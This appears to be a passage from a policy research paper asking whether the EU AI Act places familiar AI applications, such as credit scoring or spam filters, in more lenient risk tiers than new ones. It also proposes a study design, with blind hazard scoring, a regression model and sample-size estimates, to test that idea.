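| Familiar | Credit scoring (measured disparities); AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | Spam filters (hardly any data); recommender systems (mixed experimental results); income averaging (severe harm in Australia) |
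| New | Emotion recognition outside work and education (doubtful accuracy) | Companion chatbots (some deaths, scale unknown); deepfake generators (many reported incidents) |

Familiar applications such as credit scoring and medical devices can be placed above the low tier, and new ones such as companion chatbots can be placed below the high tier. But these examples were chosen to cover each combination of familiarity and tier, so they can't show how common each combination is. Familiarity could still make a low tier somewhat more likely across hundreds of applications.

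The most useful cases for the familiarity explanation are familiar applications that do serious harm but are in lower tiers. None of the three examples is fully convincing. There is no good evidence that spam filters do much damage, the evidence on recommender systems is mixed, and income averaging falls outside the Act because of a definition.

### How to test the explanation properly

No published study has tested whether familiar AI applications are in lower tiers than equally hazardous new ones. The closest is Lima and colleagues' survey of 48 systems, which has no scores for familiarity or hazard.

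A proper test would start with a sample that doesn't depend on the Act or the news. Researchers could draw applications at random from companies' and public bodies' software inventories from before April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The appliedAI database would be a convenient pilot sample, since it assigns tiers to 641 uses and gives reasons for some. But it contains only what companies describe as AI, so it probably leaves out the most familiar software.

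Specialists would then score each application's hazard without knowing its tier. They should estimate severity, probability and the number of uses separately, so that researchers can calculate both the risk to each person and the total harm. If familiar applications seemed to be classified too leniently for their total harm but not for the risk to each person, the law's focus on individual rights would explain the difference. Errors in the hazard scores can make familiarity seem to matter when it doesn't, so two panels should score every application independently. Disagreement between the panels would show how large the errors are.

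Familiarity needs two measures. One is the year of an application's first commercial use, which is objective. The other is how well people felt they knew the application, which surveys from before 2021 would show, where they exist.

Researchers could then estimate

strictness of tier = *a* + *b* × familiarity + *c* × hazard + *d* × existing law + *e* × industry strength + *f* × benefit.

Researchers could score existing law by how far the rules in force in 2021 already required checks on the application, and measure industry strength by sales and recorded lobbying from before the proposal. The model should include benefit because people see less risk in useful things. A clearly negative *b* would support the familiarity explanation, while a *b* near zero and a large *c* would support the official account. If the specialists take an application's safety record into account, any leniency that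 lawmakers based on that record will show up in *c*, and *b* will capture only the leniency that the record doesn't justify.

Old applications tend to have industries behind them, so controlling for industry strength could hide part of the effect of age. Researchers should report *b* both with and without that control.

Researchers would need about 200 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 between familiarity and tier, and about 800 for a correlation of 0.1. These figures are too low, because lawmakers wrote the high-risk list in eight broad areas and one decision often settled the tier of many similar applications. Adding other countries' laws would help only where their lawmakers hadn't copied the EU.
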